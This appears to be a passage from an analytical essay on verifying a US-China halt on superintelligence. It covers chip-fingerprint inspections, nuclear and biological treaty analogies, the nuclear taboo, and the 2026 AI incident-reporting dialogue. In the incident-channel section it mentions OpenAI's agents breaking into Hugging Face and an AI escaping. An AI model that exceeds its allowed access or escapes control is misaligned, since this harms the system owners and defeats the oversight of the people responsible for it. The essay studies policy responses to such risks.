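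In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check chips that would reveal less to inspectors. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Companies would keep records of their training, and inspectors would check whether the declared training could have produced those fingerprints. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). The method could not catch a project that used unregistered chips, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

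Model weights are the hardest to control because they are files. A government could promise to delete a dangerous model but secretly keep a copy on a few drives. An agreement could plausibly limit the training of new models, but inspectors could not prove that every copy of an old one had been deleted.

Even a good system for monitoring chips might not work for long. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Amodei guesses that better methods cut the computing power needed by three quarters each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 25,000 after one year and about 100 after five. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But an agreement that limited only large data centres would become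 harder to enforce every year.

A treaty between two countries would also leave out everyone else. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could afford the largest training runs, so the problem is small at first, but it would become serious if the cost fell as fast as Amodei's guess implies.

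### Nuclear and biological weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meets the detection condition fairly well. To make a bomb, a country needs enriched uranium or plutonium. There are few plants that produce them, and most are large and slow. Inspectors still missed much of Iraq's programme before 1991, even though Iraq had signed the treaty. After that, many governments agreed to give inspectors wider access.

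Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations in 1992, but the response failed to stop it from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. The treaty survived because a few North Korean bombs could not overpower the United States or Russia, which kept thousands. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, one country that cheated successfully could overpower all the others. The NPT also lets five countries keep their weapons, so it is a better model for stopping other countries from building superintelligence than for getting the two leading countries to hold back.

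The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. After anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly because they could expose its defences against biological weapons and its companies' trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem. AI software is more like biology than uranium in this respect, because it is easy to copy and has many peaceful uses.

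### Did a taboo prevent nuclear war?

Kunadu, the Oxford student who criticised AGI realism, thinks norms can provide some of the restraint that inspections can't. He relies on the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who argues that a "nuclear taboo" developed gradually after Hiroshima and Nagasaki and helps explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since. American officials seriously considered using them in Korea in 1953, but Kunadu says they did not consider it in the Gulf War of 1991, though small ones might have been useful against Iraqi troops.

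The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. General Colin Powell, then the top American military officer, later wrote that he had his staff study the option in 1991. They found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi division. The United States was also winning easily without them. So the taboo may have mattered, but American leaders had little military reason to break it.

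Fear of retaliation is the usual alternative explanation. It explains wars between nuclear powers well, but it works less well for Vietnam or Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. Other scholars think leaders mainly worried about setting a precedent that would harm their own country later.

An experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) suggests that the nuclear taboo is weak among the American public. When asked about an attack on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory, about a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike if conventional weapons would work equally well, but about half did if the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Presidents may feel the taboo more strongly than voters because they would have to give the order.

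Even if Tannenwald is right, the nuclear taboo she describes is against using a weapon rather than building one. Everyone would know if a country used a nuclear bomb, so the taboo doesn't require inspectors, but a country could secretly break a norm against training superintelligence. The nuclear taboo also took decades to develop, after two bombings had shown people what the weapon did.

### Kunadu's alternative

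Kunadu prefers smaller measures to a treaty halting AI. They include tighter controls where AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, restrictions on hardware, and international systems for checking compliance. He also wants the United States to favour defensive uses of AI and avoid military abilities that few wars would require but that would make an uncontrolled AI more dangerous. He does not think any single measure would be enough. If three measures each removed a fifth of the risk that remained, together they would cut it by about half.

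These measures are easier to keep than a halt because a country gains less by breaking them. For example, in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country would gain a decisive advantage by breaking that promise. But neither could easily check whether the other was keeping it, and Rendall and his co-authors doubt that every nuclear power would follow such a rule, since a country falling behind might want automatic retaliation.

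Kunadu argues that the United States could use export controls to limit China's access to chips useful for dangerous AI while working with it on shared risks. He is right that rivals often do both, as the superpowers did during the Cold War. Records of chip sales could also help inspectors later. But the Chinese government is unlikely to see the controls as a safety measure when American officials defend them as a way to stay ahead.

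He also points out that both countries have signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, and that China has about a tenth as many warheads as the United States. This is weaker evidence for norms than it seems, because the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Kunadu admits he isn't certain what should replace AGI realism. He says that the Trump administration's motives may make a change of course impossible and that it may already be too late. His doubts are reasonable, because norms take time to develop and Aschenbrenner's forecast leaves very little. Shared safety research may be more realistic in the short term. Rendall and his co-authors think it could succeed even if everything else failed, because whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it.

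### Amodei's proposal and the talks with China

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed. Like the companies' own pauses that summer, this shows that developers can accept some restraint and let outsiders see some of their secrets. But neither company offered to admit inspectors from China.

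The essay is still a small piece of evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument. Amodei believes that superintelligence is near, dangerous and enormously valuable, and he concluded that his industry should slow down. So people who understand how valuable superintelligence would be do not always decide to race for it. But he does not run a government, and he still wants the United States to stay ahead.

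The American and Chinese governments opened a new dialogue on AI in the same month. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to keep talking. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

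Such a channel could prevent a war. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could tell Beijing that it was not an attack. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He adds that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A report that an AI had escaped could reveal the AI's capabilities, so even this modest step involves some of the risk that makes states refuse inspections.

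Neither side seemed to expect much more. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said before his trip to China in November that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. He hoped to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to keep people in control. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics: common definitions of serious risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework that would include more countries. It raised the question of what should happen if one side failed to report an incident, but did not mention slowing AI development.

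Trump and Xi were due to discuss the channel at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and their governments chose 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

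These talks show that the two governments are willing to discuss the dangers of AI, which is more than Aschenbrenner's argument might suggest. They are not yet evidence against premise 5, because neither government has agreed to give up anything that would help it win a race. An agreement to limit large training runs and let each side verify the other's compliance would be evidence against it, even if the limit were high.

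*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri published three days before the planned November round of talks, proposed that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could make commercial AI safer in both countries, but they would not restrain a secret government project, which might never release anything.
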